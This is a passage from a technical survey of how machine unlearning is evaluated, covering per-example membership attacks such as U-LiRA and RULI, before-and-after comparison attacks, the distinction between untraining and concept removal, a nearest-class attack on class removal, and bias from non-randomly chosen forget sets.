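The competition also shows why the choice of unseen data matters. The forget set contained only two of the ten age groups, and retrained models got 85.6% of those faces right. The original model got 96.4% of the test images right, so a company that used ordinary test accuracy as its target would have aimed about 11 points above the retrained models.

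### An attack tuned to each photograph

Outsiders can't retrain on exactly the right data, as the organisers could, but they can train imitations of the retrained model. Hayes and colleagues used such imitations in a 2024 paper that made the objection to averages explicit. They call the usual membership tests population attacks because these tests apply one rule to every image. Their alternative, U-LiRA, builds a separate attack for each image. It adapts LiRA, an attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The paper that introduced SCRUB had already tried a version of the same idea.

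For a given photograph, the attacker collects shadow models of two kinds. The first kind trained on the photograph and then unlearned it, and the second kind never trained on it. The attacker records the probability $p$ that each model gives to the label, converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ so that the values follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and fits a normal distribution to each group. If $o$ is the value from the model under attack, the probability that the photograph was in the training set is

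$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_{\text{forgotten}},\sigma^2_{\text{forgotten}})}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_{\text{forgotten}},\sigma^2_{\text{forgotten}}) + \mathcal{N}(o;\mu_{\text{unseen}},\sigma^2_{\text{unseen}})}.$$

Perfect unlearning would give 0.5 for every photograph. In the invented case above, the ordinary chair would give almost 1 if the method regularly pushed it down to about 0.10, because models that never trained on the chair almost never go that low.

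The experiments used 256 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. From each network, the researchers unlearned 40 different random sets of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these as shadow models and attacked the other half. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or L1-sparse, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which would normally count as nearly successful unlearning, but U-LiRA's accuracy stayed substantially higher. The population attack did worse even though it had the advantage of learning its rule from the model it was attacking.

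Some methods made certain forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. Unlearning also harmed people who had not requested deletion. With two leading methods, more than half of the images in the retain set leaked more afterward.

The size of the gap between the two attacks may be partly due to how the models were trained. They trained on half the data without the usual random crops and flips, so they reached only 73% accuracy on test images and had probably memorised more than a well-trained classifier would.

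### RULI and its two questions

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* introduced the evaluation framework RULI in 2025. RULI separates two questions that U-LiRA combines.

One privacy question is whether an attacker with only the unlearned model can tell if a photograph was forgotten or was never in the training set. The right comparison is with models that never trained on the photograph but have unlearned other data, because unlearning changes how a model responds to all images. This comparison applies the unseen-data criterion to one photograph at a time.

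The second question applies the retraining criterion. Can an evaluator tell whether an output came from a model that unlearned the photograph or from one trained without it? The researchers call this efficacy and present it as an audit for a developer to run, not as an attack by an outsider.

RULI also lets the attacker choose the targets. The researchers first ran LiRA to find images that a model had memorised strongly, which they call vulnerable, and others that it had hardly memorised, which they call protected. They then had unlearning methods remove 600 vulnerable images mixed with 600 protected ones. This was usually harder for the methods than removing vulnerable images alone. The researchers suspect that an update averaged over a mixed batch doesn't change the model enough to unlearn the vulnerable images in it.

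They trained 90 shadow models, about 30 for each role an image can have. The table shows the attacks' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ten runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method and target images | Forgotten or never trained on? | Unlearned or retrained? |
|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse, random images from one class | 51.7% | 65.6% |
| L1-sparse, vulnerable among protected | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| SCRUB, random images from one class | 53.3% | 65.1% |
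| SCRUB, vulnerable among protected | 65.5% | 67.4% |

For the mixed sets, the privacy figures count only the vulnerable images.

The privacy column supports the objection to averages. SCRUB looks safe on random images, but the attack is right about two thirds of the time on the images the model had memorised most. The choice of targets mattered more than the form of the attack. The researchers' own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB was right 53.75% of the time on random images from one class and 62.8% of the time on the vulnerable ones.

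Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*. After gradient ascent on one such model, U-LiRA detected 1.63% of randomly chosen forgotten texts at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At the same false alarm rate, it detected 17.23% of deliberately mislabelled texts, whose wrong labels a model can't predict without having trained on them.

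The two criteria give different results for L1-sparse. An attacker can barely tell whether an L1-sparse model forgot an image or never trained on it, but an evaluator can usually tell its outputs from those of a model that trained without the image. L1-sparse removes many weights, which also changes the model's answers on images it never trained on, so much of the difference from retraining may reveal nothing about the forgotten image. The RULI researchers state that their efficacy results do not show a privacy leak.

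The difference can still matter to other people. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, L1-sparse classified 57.5% of the forgotten images correctly, close to the retrained model's 59.5%. But on vulnerable images that were supposed to stay in the model, L1-sparse got 45% right, while the retrained model got 96%. Comparing forgotten images with unseen ones would miss this damage, because that comparison doesn't include the retained images.

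### Comparing the model before and after unlearning

Everything so far assumes that the attacker sees only the final model, but customers could often query the original model too, or kept its answers. Suppose that the original classifier gave a withdrawn photograph a probability of 0.99 and the unlearned one gives it 0.80, just as it does for similar unseen photographs. The photograph looks unseen to an attacker who has only the final model. An attacker who has both answers can tell that it was withdrawn, because an unseen photograph would have had about 0.80 both times and a retained one about 0.99 both times.

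Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, trained a small network to sort images into forgotten, retained and unseen from those two probabilities. When they retrained a Tiny-ImageNet ResNet-18 from scratch without the forgotten images, the attack's F1 score on those images was 0.91. On CINIC-10 it was only 0.55, compared with about 0.33 for guessing among three equal groups. The attack relies on a difference between the two probabilities, and there is none for an ordinary cat image that gets 0.98 from both models.

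More thorough removal can make the exposure worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, the F1 score was lower after gradient ascent (0.78) than after retraining. Fu and colleagues explain that approximate methods leave some influence behind, so the predictions for some forgotten images change as little as those for retained ones. In a similar experiment on 64 texts, Du and colleagues correctly identified about 28 with a single mistake when the model was retrained, and at most about 10 when one of four approximate methods was used. However, when the attacker measured the change in either of two other ways instead of by the loss, the retrained model was the least exposed of the five.

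This attack counts as much against the retraining criterion as against the unseen-data criterion, which it is sometimes used to criticise. A retrained model is the ideal under both, and the attack worked on one. The problem is that the same people can see both the old model and the new one. A company can withdraw the old model, though it can't recall answers that customers have saved. It can also limit what its models reveal. Fu and colleagues tested three defences: giving only the predicted class, training with differential privacy, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. All three weakened the attack, and dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

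### The cost of retraining and the effect of chance

Critics of the retraining criterion most often object that nobody can apply it where it matters most. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, a large language model released in 2023. Testing each example requires many retrained models. The most careful form of the competition's evaluation uses 20 repetitions with 1,024 newly retrained models each, or 20,480 in total. Comparing forgotten photographs with unseen ones requires one model and a few hundred pictures.

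Triantafillou and colleagues accept that unlearning loses its purpose if every deletion request needs an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining. They suggest that developers could test a method once and then rely on it, provided its performance carries over to new forget sets and new data. When they moved the top entries from faces to handwritten characters with light adjustment, some still beat the older methods, but others did not, and for one of them they found no settings that worked.

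A second reply is that the result of retraining varies with the random seed, so one retrained model's output can't show what retraining would produce in general. Hayes and colleagues found that even the order of the training examples strongly affects how exposed a given image is after unlearning.

The formal definition allows for this by comparing distributions of models, which requires more retraining. If 60% of retrained models and 70% of unlearned ones classify a certain photograph as a cat, it takes about 180 models of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing the models' predicted probabilities instead of whether their answers are right usually reduces that number, but one retrained model is never enough to judge a single photograph.

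A less demanding test also answers part of the objection to averages. RULI's privacy test checks each photograph individually and keeps the unseen-data criterion. It needs shadow models, but they don't have to reproduce the company's exact retain set. It can't show whether the unlearned model differs from a retrained one in other ways.

### Telling unlearned models from retrained controls

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest form of the retraining criterion. It defines a game in which an adversary receives the original model, all the training data, the forget set and a full description of the unlearning method. A challenger then presents two models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained without the forget set, and the adversary must tell which is which. A method passes if no efficient adversary can do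 noticeably better than guessing.

Some simple models pass the comparison with a retrained model. A nearest-neighbour classifier only stores its training examples, so deleting one gives exactly the same model as training without it.

The researchers tested four unlearning methods on ResNet-18 neural networks trained on CIFAR-10: Bad Teacher, selective synaptic dampening, Amnesiac (which reverses the training updates that involved forgotten examples) and certified deep unlearning (which adds noise and has a formal guarantee). The adversary was right more than 60% of the time for random forget sets of every size they tried, and larger sets were easier to detect. When the forget set was a whole class, the adversary was always right. With 128 trials for each setting, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so a success rate just above 60% is only a little over two standard errors above the 50%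 expected from guessing, but the results for larger sets are much stronger evidence.

One of the adversary's two clues was a membership attack on the forgotten images, which usually gave the unlearned model a lower score than the retrained control. This is the same kind of overshoot that gave Bad Teacher an AUC of 0.25 on Tiny-ImageNet, so comparing the forgotten images with unseen ones could also reveal it.

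The other clue was how closely a model's predictions matched those of the original. Unlearned models usually stayed much closer to it than retrained ones did. With this clue alone, the adversary recognised certified deep unlearning every time, at all five noise levels tested. But, as in the comparisons of representations, part of this closeness comes from starting with the original's weights. The clue therefore proves that nobody retrained the model, but not that the model remembers the photographs.

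Brimhall and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can pass when training involves chance, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches the result. The proof is correct, but it means that some sound unlearning methods fail too. Suppose the company retrained from scratch with a fixed, publicly known random seed. The adversary could repeat the procedure and recognise the new model every time, even though that model was never trained on the withdrawn photographs. Losing this game is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than losing a game about particular photographs.

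The researchers also show that noise from differential privacy could satisfy the definition, but only with so much noise that the model is no better than an untrained one. Useful approximate methods can hardly meet this standard, so although it is still good for finding differences from a retrained model, it is a poor rule for deciding whether a company has honoured a request.

### Who needs the stricter test

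Comparing each example with a retrained model matters most to people whose data are unusual. If a hospital patient has a rare condition, few other records would lead the model to the same prediction, so whatever remains after unlearning probably comes from that patient's own record. A good average result across a thousand ordinary patients is almost no evidence that the model has forgotten this patient.

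Comparing each example with a retrained model also matters when the model will go on making decisions about the same person. If a lender trained on a false record of a default, the borrower needs the answer the model would have given without that record. Looking like a typical new applicant isn't enough, because this borrower may be safer or riskier than a typical one. Someone who must show a court or regulator that a record no longer affects the model also needs to know what the model would have done without it. Researchers who claim that a new method approximates retraining need this stricter test too, and they can usually run it on small models.

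For other purposes, comparing each example with a retrained model is unnecessary. Triantafillou and colleagues say that simpler measures, such as the gap in accuracy, may be enough for some problems. A shop that removes old product photographs to keep its classifier up to date mainly cares whether the classifier works. The company with 200 withdrawn photographs is somewhere in between. It could compare the whole set with unseen photographs, and use a retrained model to check only the few that are mislabelled or unlike anything in the retain set.

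## The case for removing a whole class or concept

Sometimes the aim is to remove an ability rather than the influence of particular examples. If the company has to stop its classifier from recognising cats, removing the 200 withdrawn photographs has almost no effect, because the training set still contains thousands of other cat photographs. The concept-removal criterion therefore uses a different reference model, one trained without any cat photographs.

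### Untraining and unlearning

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou and colleagues start from the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, and learning also reduces its errors on new examples from the same source. Similarly, they say, untraining undoes the effect of training on the forget set, while unlearning removes what the model knows about the kind of thing the forget set contains.

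Let $S_{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples of that kind. The forget set $S$ may contain only some of them. Writing $\approx$ for "has nearly the same distribution as", the two goals are

$$\text{untraining:}\quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S),$$

$$\text{unlearning:}\quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S_{\text{full}}).$$

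The method receives the same forget set under both the retraining criterion and the concept-removal criterion, but under the concept-removal criterion it has to generalise from those examples to the rest of the class or concept.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of simple shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. The original model classifies every shape correctly. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two forgotten circles correctly because the retain set contains several other circles, but it misclassifies the star because the retain set contains few other stars. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", the model misclassifies all circles and stars, including those outside the forget set, but classifies every other shape correctly.

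A model trained without a concept can still classify some examples of it correctly, although the illustration assumes that a model trained without circles or stars would misclassify them all. When Chundawat and colleagues removed every baby from a group of people in the training data, the retrained model still classified 82% of babies correctly. This is the right result under the definition, because unlearning only requires the model to do no better than one that never trained on the concept.

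The memorisation score measures how much an example helps the model predict that same example. Triantafillou and colleagues add cross-influence, which measures how much example $i$ helps with another example $j$:

$$\mathrm{xinf}(\mathcal{A}, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

If a forget set has little influence on itself or on other examples, untraining it leaves the model as it was. If it influences only itself, the model gets worse only on the forgotten examples, and if it also influences others, the model gets worse on those too. An ordinary cat photograph has little influence, so untraining it would barely change the model, but unlearning the concept of cats, with that photograph as the example, would require a large change.

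A model trained with differential privacy barely depends on any single example, so it needs no untraining when one person withdraws one photograph, but it may still recognise cats perfectly well. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. With the simplest form of differential privacy, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for one photograph becomes 10 for a hundred, so removing all hundred could change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000.

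The distinction also affects which tests and methods are suitable. A membership attack might fail to identify any of the forgotten photographs while the model still recognises cats, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the concept has been removed. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when the list was incomplete.

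### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to use the word the other way round.

| Goal | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of specified examples | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| Remove a kind of knowledge or behaviour | Unlearning | Suppression, editing, alignment or another term |

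Developers of large language models often speak of making a model "forget" harmful behaviour. Yoon and colleagues object that such goals depend on a policy, not on a set of data. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

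Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unlearning has the same difficulty. A forget set with only some examples of a concept doesn't determine which concept is meant. A hundred photographs of kingfishers could stand for kingfishers, blue birds or birds in general. The researchers restrict their definition to concepts with a well-defined set of training examples. This excludes general abilities such as detecting edges, which a network can learn from many different images.

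The two positions agree when somebody can list every training example of a concept. In that case $S = S_{\text{full}}$, the two formulas above are identical, and deleting those examples is also machine unlearning in Yoon and colleagues' sense. The positions differ on cases where the list is incomplete or the boundary of the concept is a matter of choice.

Deleting a specified dataset can also require removing a general ability from the model. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack that improvement. The unlearned model must therefore lack it too, and teaching it to refuse the original questions would not be enough.

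One compromise is to keep "unlearning" for everything and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if authors reserved "data unlearning" for claims about matching a retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied, because the labels could describe either a method's input or its result. A method given some data might change nothing, or it might remove a whole concept.

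Earlier work supports Yoon and colleagues, since Cao and Yang measured completeness in 2015 by comparing a system with a retrained one. But the choice of word matters less than stating which examples should be left out when training the reference model.

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built image datasets containing slightly altered copies of certain training images. They removed one original image at a time, left its copies in place, and tried to reconstruct the removed image from the model. They conclude that most unlearning methods, and even retraining from scratch, leave some of the image's influence behind.

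This conclusion can't be right under the retraining criterion, because a model retrained without an image has no influence from training on it. Whatever the reconstruction recovers comes from the copies, which were not in the forget set. Xu and colleagues define unlearning as removing a sample's complete influence, including the influence it shares with similar samples. That amounts to concept removal, with the image and all its copies as $S_{\text{full}}$. Someone who withdraws a photograph may well want the near-copies removed too, but then the copies belong in the forget set.

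### Removing 100 kingfishers or all 1,000

Suppose a classifier recognises 200 bird species and was trained on 1,000 photographs of each. One request is to forget 100 of the kingfisher photographs, chosen at random, and another is to forget all 1,000. The table gives invented figures for the share of kingfishers each model recognises.

| Model | Forgotten kingfishers | Unseen kingfishers |
|---|---|---|
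| Original | 99% | 90% |
| Retrained without 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Retrained without all 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

For the first request, the original model's accuracy on unseen kingfishers is a good target. The retrained model still has 900 kingfishers to learn from, so it recognises about 90 of the 100 forgotten ones. For the second request, the same reasoning would give a target of 900 out of 1,000, but the right number is zero, because a model that never trained on an example labelled "kingfisher" learns never to give that answer. The second substitution in the LoTUS target, which uses the original model in place of the retrained one, therefore fails completely for the second request.

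Real measurements look much the same. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) reports results for removing a single class from Tiny-ImageNet. The original model recognised 66% of the unseen images of that class, and a model retrained without it recognised none. On unseen images of the other classes, both models were correct about 64% of the time.

A developer could avoid the substitution by measuring the unlearned model's accuracy on both groups. A retrained model would pass this test with 0% on both forgotten and unseen kingfishers, but so would a model with 90% on both, or 45% on both. The comparison can show whether the forgotten photographs stand out from other kingfishers, but not whether the model still recognises the species. Continued training on the remaining kingfishers helps keep accuracy near the right level when there are 900 of them, but when none remain, the comparison doesn't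 show what that level should be.

The retraining and concept-removal criteria agree on the second request, because its forget set contains every kingfisher. They differ by 90 percentage points on the first. If only the 100 photographs are due for deletion, the model should still recognise about 90 of them after successful unlearning. If they are samples of a species the model must no longer recognise, it should recognise none of them.

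### LoTUS without an unseen set

When a whole class goes, the retain set no longer holds the other images of that class that LoTUS's usual target requires. Spartalis and colleagues reason that no global information about the class should then survive, so there is nothing for unseen images to estimate. They drop the unseen set and aim for zero accuracy on the forgotten class. The temperature becomes

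$$\tau = \exp\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{unlearned}}, S)\big).$$

They base the target of zero on what they observed after retraining models without a class. That target works for a class with its own label, like the kingfishers, but not in general. It would have been 82 points too low for the babies, who shared the label "people" with men, women, boys and girls.

The formula also has the odd effect of pushing the student back towards recognising the forgotten class as its accuracy on that class approaches zero. Suppose the forgotten class is pizza, the model starts with 100% accuracy on it, and the teacher gives a photograph a 99% probability of being pizza, with the rest spread evenly over Tiny-ImageNet's other 199 classes. With $\alpha = 2$, the temperature starts at about 7.4. Ignoring the noise, the student's target for pizza drops to about 2%, compared with 0.5% for each other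 class. Once the accuracy has fallen to 20%, the temperature is about 1.5 and the target for pizza is back up to 79%. Most of the forgetting probably comes from continued training on a retain set without pizza.

LoTUS still had a smaller average gap from retraining than the eight alternatives. After removing pizza from a ResNet18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, LoTUS had a gap of 9 points, and the next best method had a gap of 29. For a CIFAR-100 class, the gaps were 12 and 28 points. LoTUS took 1.3 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 42 for retraining.

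Forgetting could be incomplete despite these averages. With a mean of about 9 points over four measures, any one of them could be as high as 37 points, so the unlearned model could still have recognised more than a third of the forgotten pizzas.

The predicted probabilities were further from a retrained model's than in the experiments with random forget sets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, in units of 1/10,000, was 37 after LoTUS removed pizza, compared with 0.6 after it removed a random tenth of Tiny-ImageNet. Selective synaptic dampening had a slightly lower divergence for pizza, at 35, but both figures varied by more than 10 between runs. On CIFAR-100, LoTUS had the lowest divergence, at 25, and the next best method had 45.

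### The nearest-class attack

A target of zero accuracy doesn't specify which wrong answers the model should give. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (first titled *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that retrained models assign most images of a forgotten class to a few similar classes. For example, a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles tends to classify them as trucks.

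They turned this pattern into an attack on class removal:

1. Train three models without the forgotten class.
2. For each remaining class, such as trucks, train a simple classifier on the model's raw score for "truck", so that it separates unseen trucks from unseen images of the other remaining classes.
3. Apply this classifier to unseen automobiles and record the share that it takes for trucks.
4. Choose the class with the highest share, averaged over the three models, as the nearest class.
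5. Calculate the same share for the unlearned model and compare it with the retrained models' share.

The attack tests whether the model treats new images of automobiles as a model trained without automobiles would. It doesn't use the forgotten training images.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over removing each of the ten classes in turn. The membership score comes from a standard attack. The original model scores about 0 and a retrained model scores 100. TREW is Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' own unlearning method.

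| Model | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on forgotten class | Membership score | Share assigned to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8% | 0% | 100 | 95% |
| Further training on retained data | 85.6% | 0% | 97 | 85% |
| L1-sparse | 93.2% | 0.9% | 100 | 14% |
| SCRUB | 91.1% | 0% | 85 | 10% |
| SalUn | 92.1% | 0% | 96 | 10% |
| TREW | 94.3% | 0% | 98 | 96% |

L1-sparse and SalUn look almost perfect on accuracy and the membership score but differ greatly from retraining on the last measure. Further training on retained data, the simplest method, comes much closer to retraining on that measure, but it lowers the model's accuracy on the other classes by 9 points.

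Standard membership tests are easy to pass when a whole class is removed, because many of them use only the model's confidence. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* describes a test that learns to separate training images from test images in the retained classes, then applies the same rule to the forgotten class. It flagged 99.4% of the forgotten images as memorised in the original model and none in the retrained one. A model that only becomes less confident about the class can score close to the retrained model.

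The low shares in the last column suggest that the networks still represent automobiles as something distinct. A model that had lost the concept would confuse automobiles with trucks, so one that consistently avoids this must be able to tell them apart. Plots of the networks' representations support this, since automobiles merged with trucks in the retrained network but still formed a fairly separate cluster after L1-sparse or SalUn. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about many methods and attributes their apparent success mainly to a mismatch between the last layer and the features it receives.

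The attack also works for an outsider without the training data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained the original model on one part of CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker the other part. The attacker used it to train a single model without automobiles, which classified 83% of automobiles as trucks. The original model classified 2% of them as trucks after unlearning with SalUn and 9% after unlearning with SCRUB.

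### Redistributing the probability

TREW trains the model on the forgotten images with a target that imitates a retrained model's mistakes. It first sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and scales up the other probabilities $p(y)$ to sum to 1, giving $\tilde p(y)$. It then shifts probability towards similar classes by multiplying each $\tilde p(y)$ by a weight, $e^{\beta s_y}$, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 again.

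Here $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the forgotten class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. TREW calculates $s_y$ from the weights of the original model's last layer. Suppose the original model gives an image 90% for automobile, 4% for truck and 6% for everything else. Rescaling gives truck 40%. If the shift then doubles truck's weight relative to the others, its share rises to 57%.

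*Delete and Retain* (2025) uses a cruder version of this idea for text, giving each document from a deleted class the original model's next most likely label.

With rescaling alone, the unlearned model assigned 47% of automobiles to trucks, compared with 90% for retrained models. Adding the shift at its default strength, $\beta = 10$, raised the figure to 82%. At $\beta = 20$ it reached 99%, but accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94% to 78%. The paper's tables mark a higher share as better, but its stated measure of success is the gap from the retrained models. By that measure, 82% is slightly better than 99% because it is closer to 90%.

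TREW's near-perfect average in the table also includes errors in both directions that cancel out. In the main experiment on automobiles, it reached 84% where retrained models reached 90%, so it must have scored above the retrained models on some other classes. TREW's designers also built it around the pattern that their own attack measures, so success on that attack is weaker evidence than success on an independent one. On U-LiRA, which compares each image's output with those of shadow models, an attacker was right 71% of the time against TREW, 72% against SCRUB and 97.5% against SalUn. SCRUB therefore does about as well as TREW on this attack, although it does as badly as SalUn on the attack from TREW's designers. The U-LiRA test used only three shadow models of each kind.

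*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) uses separate methods for forgetting classes and random sets of examples. To forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the second method trains the model on slightly altered copies of the forgotten images that the original model misclassifies, which lowers its confidence on the forgotten images. Strong membership attacks then did no better than guessing. Lower confidence is a sensible aim there, because a retrained model could still recognize the classes, but it isn't enough when the model should no longer recognize the class at all.

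### What the request is for

Triantafillou and colleagues assign some uses of unlearning to untraining and others to concept removal. In their view, untraining suits deleting people's data at their request, removing known mislabelled or outdated examples, and making a particular copyrighted passage harder to extract. Concept removal suits removing dangerous knowledge, an artistic style or a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, because the developer has only some examples of what must be removed.

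A photographer who withdraws 100 kingfisher photographs wants the model to stop depending on those pictures. The photographer has no claim on what the model learned from other people's kingfisher photographs, and a model that failed on kingfishers would be worse for everyone else. If the 100 photographs are a random sample, comparing them with unseen kingfisher photographs is a reasonable test.

A conservation agency might instead worry that poachers will use the classifier to identify a rare bird species. It would need the model to stop recognising the species, even if none of the forgotten photographs stood out from unseen ones. Unseen photographs of the bird are still useful for testing whether the model can recognise it. If the model recognises 90% of them, the removal has failed, even if it recognises the same share of the forgotten photographs.

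A privacy request can also require removing an entire class. Spartalis and colleagues consider removing particular examples more realistic for privacy and security, but a system that identifies employees by their faces may have one class for each person. When somebody leaves and withdraws all their photographs, the original model will still recognise new pictures of them, so its accuracy on those pictures is the wrong target for the unlearned model. The right reference is a model that has never trained on that person's face.

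## Forget sets that were not chosen at random

Suppose the user who withdrew 200 photographs chose them because they were blurry. They still come from the same cameras and classes as the rest of the company's training set, but the split between forgotten and unseen photographs is no longer random. Swapping a blurry forgotten photograph with a sharp unseen one would give a forget set this user would never have chosen. A classifier retrained on the other 49,800 photographs will probably make more mistakes on the blurry ones than on the unseen ones, although it trained on neither.

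The direction of the error depends on what people withdraw. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the retrained model classifies example $x$ correctly, and $w(x)$ the chance that somebody puts $x$ in the forget set. If the selection barely changes the retrained model as a whole, its expected accuracy on the forget set is about

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(x)\,a(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[w(x)]} = \mathbb{E}[a(x)] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w(x), a(x))}{\mathbb{E}[w(x)]}.$$

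The first term on the right is the accuracy on unseen data. If the forget set is chosen at random, $w$ is constant, so the covariance is zero. If people mostly withdraw easy examples, the covariance is positive and the retrained model is more accurate on the forget set than on unseen data; if they mostly withdraw hard ones, it is less accurate. A selection rule unrelated to difficulty, such as the first letter of the file name, creates no such difference.

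Lemma 1 guarantees a small gap only when the forget set is chosen at random. For other forget sets, a larger set doesn't reduce the gap, because the covariance term stays the same size. A retrained model was 9 points less accurate on the MUFAC faces than on unseen faces, and that is a fairly mild case.

### Easy examples

*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches for the forget sets whose influence seems hardest to remove. Its algorithm gives every training image a weight between 0 and 1 and runs a short unlearning procedure on the weighted images. It then shifts weight towards the images on which the model still has a low loss. After about 20 rounds, the images with the highest weights form the "worst-case forget set".

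They then retrained ResNet-18 networks without these images. Their metric, "unlearning accuracy", is the error rate on the forget set, so 0% means the retrained model classified every forgotten image correctly. The table gives error rates in per cent for retrained models.

| Data and share removed | Random forget set | Selected forget set | Test set, after removing the selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
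| CIFAR-10, 1% | 5.85 | 0.00 | 6.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 5.76 | 0.00 | 5.40 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 25.06 | 0.13 | 24.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 36.40 | 0.78 | 35.13 |

The retrained model's error on random forget sets is close to its test error, as the exchangeability argument predicts, but its error on the selected sets is almost zero. When 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) is removed, the retrained model misclassifies about 29 of those images if they were chosen at random and none if the algorithm picked them. Its test accuracy is about 93% in both cases, so the gap arises because the selected images are easier, not because the model is better.

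An accuracy target taken from unseen data would require the unlearned model to misclassify about 33 of the 500 selected images, all of which a retrained model classifies correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet, it would require about 3,500 errors on the 10,000 selected images, where a retrained model makes 78. Membership attacks mislead in the same way. The attack that Fan and colleagues used classified 12.89% of the randomly chosen forgotten images as non-members of the retrained model's training set, but none of the 500 selected ones. An evaluator who expected forgotten images to look like unseen ones would conclude that retraining had failed.

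For such a set, barely changing the model gives nearly the same result as retraining. One of the methods tested, CF-k, only continues training the network's last layer on the retain set. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was to be forgotten, its average gap from retraining over four measures was 4.36 points for random images and 0.08 for selected ones. SalUn, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images, matched retraining poorly on the selected images. The attack classified 96% of them as non-members after SalUn, compared with none after retraining.

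The selected images seem to be the typical ones. In a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, a large share of the selected images showed blonde women, and most of the blond people in that dataset are women. On CIFAR-100, a network trained without the selected 5% or 10% of training images was slightly more accurate on test images than one trained on all of them.

Fan and colleagues suggest that because retraining fails to unlearn these images, we should reconsider defining exact unlearning as retraining. Like Xu and colleagues' conclusion about retraining, this argument applies only if the goal is to remove a concept, which requires a larger forget set.

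### Memorised examples

Hard examples shift the error in the opposite direction. A retrained model mostly fails on a forget set with high memorisation scores, while an unseen set mixes easy and hard examples.

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) sorted training images by this score and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each. One set held the images with the lowest scores, one those with scores nearest 0.5, and one those with the highest scores. The table shows the accuracy of retrained models in per cent.

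| Data | Memorisation | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Low | 99.7 | 84.3 |
| | Medium | 73.6 | 83.0 |
| | High | 23.4 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Low | 99.9 | 74.1 |
| | Medium | 52.6 | 72.8 |
| | High | 2.6 | 73.6 |

The original models classify almost all of these forgotten images correctly, so with a score of 0.5 we would expect retrained models to classify about 50% of the medium sets correctly. Their accuracy is close to that on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, so the scores are only a rough guide to what happens when a whole group of images is removed at once.

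The original models got 84.4% of CIFAR-10's test images right and 75.0% of CIFAR-100's. A company that used these figures as targets for the highly memorised sets would stop unlearning while accuracy on those sets was still 61 and 72 points too high, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the model would still correctly label about 1,800 images that a retrained model gets wrong.

For the low-memorisation set, the same target is 15 points too low. After SalUn, the CIFAR-10 model got 81% of the forgotten images and 79% of the test images right, so the forgotten images look unseen when judged by accuracy. But a retrained model gets 99.7% of the forgotten images right, which means SalUn introduced roughly 550 unnecessary errors.

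An average over the whole forget set can hide both problems. If 80% of a forget set came from the low group and 20% from the high group, a retrained model would get about 84% of it right, the same as on unseen images. The target would be correct only by coincidence, and an unlearning method could meet it by misclassifying easy images without forgetting the memorised ones.

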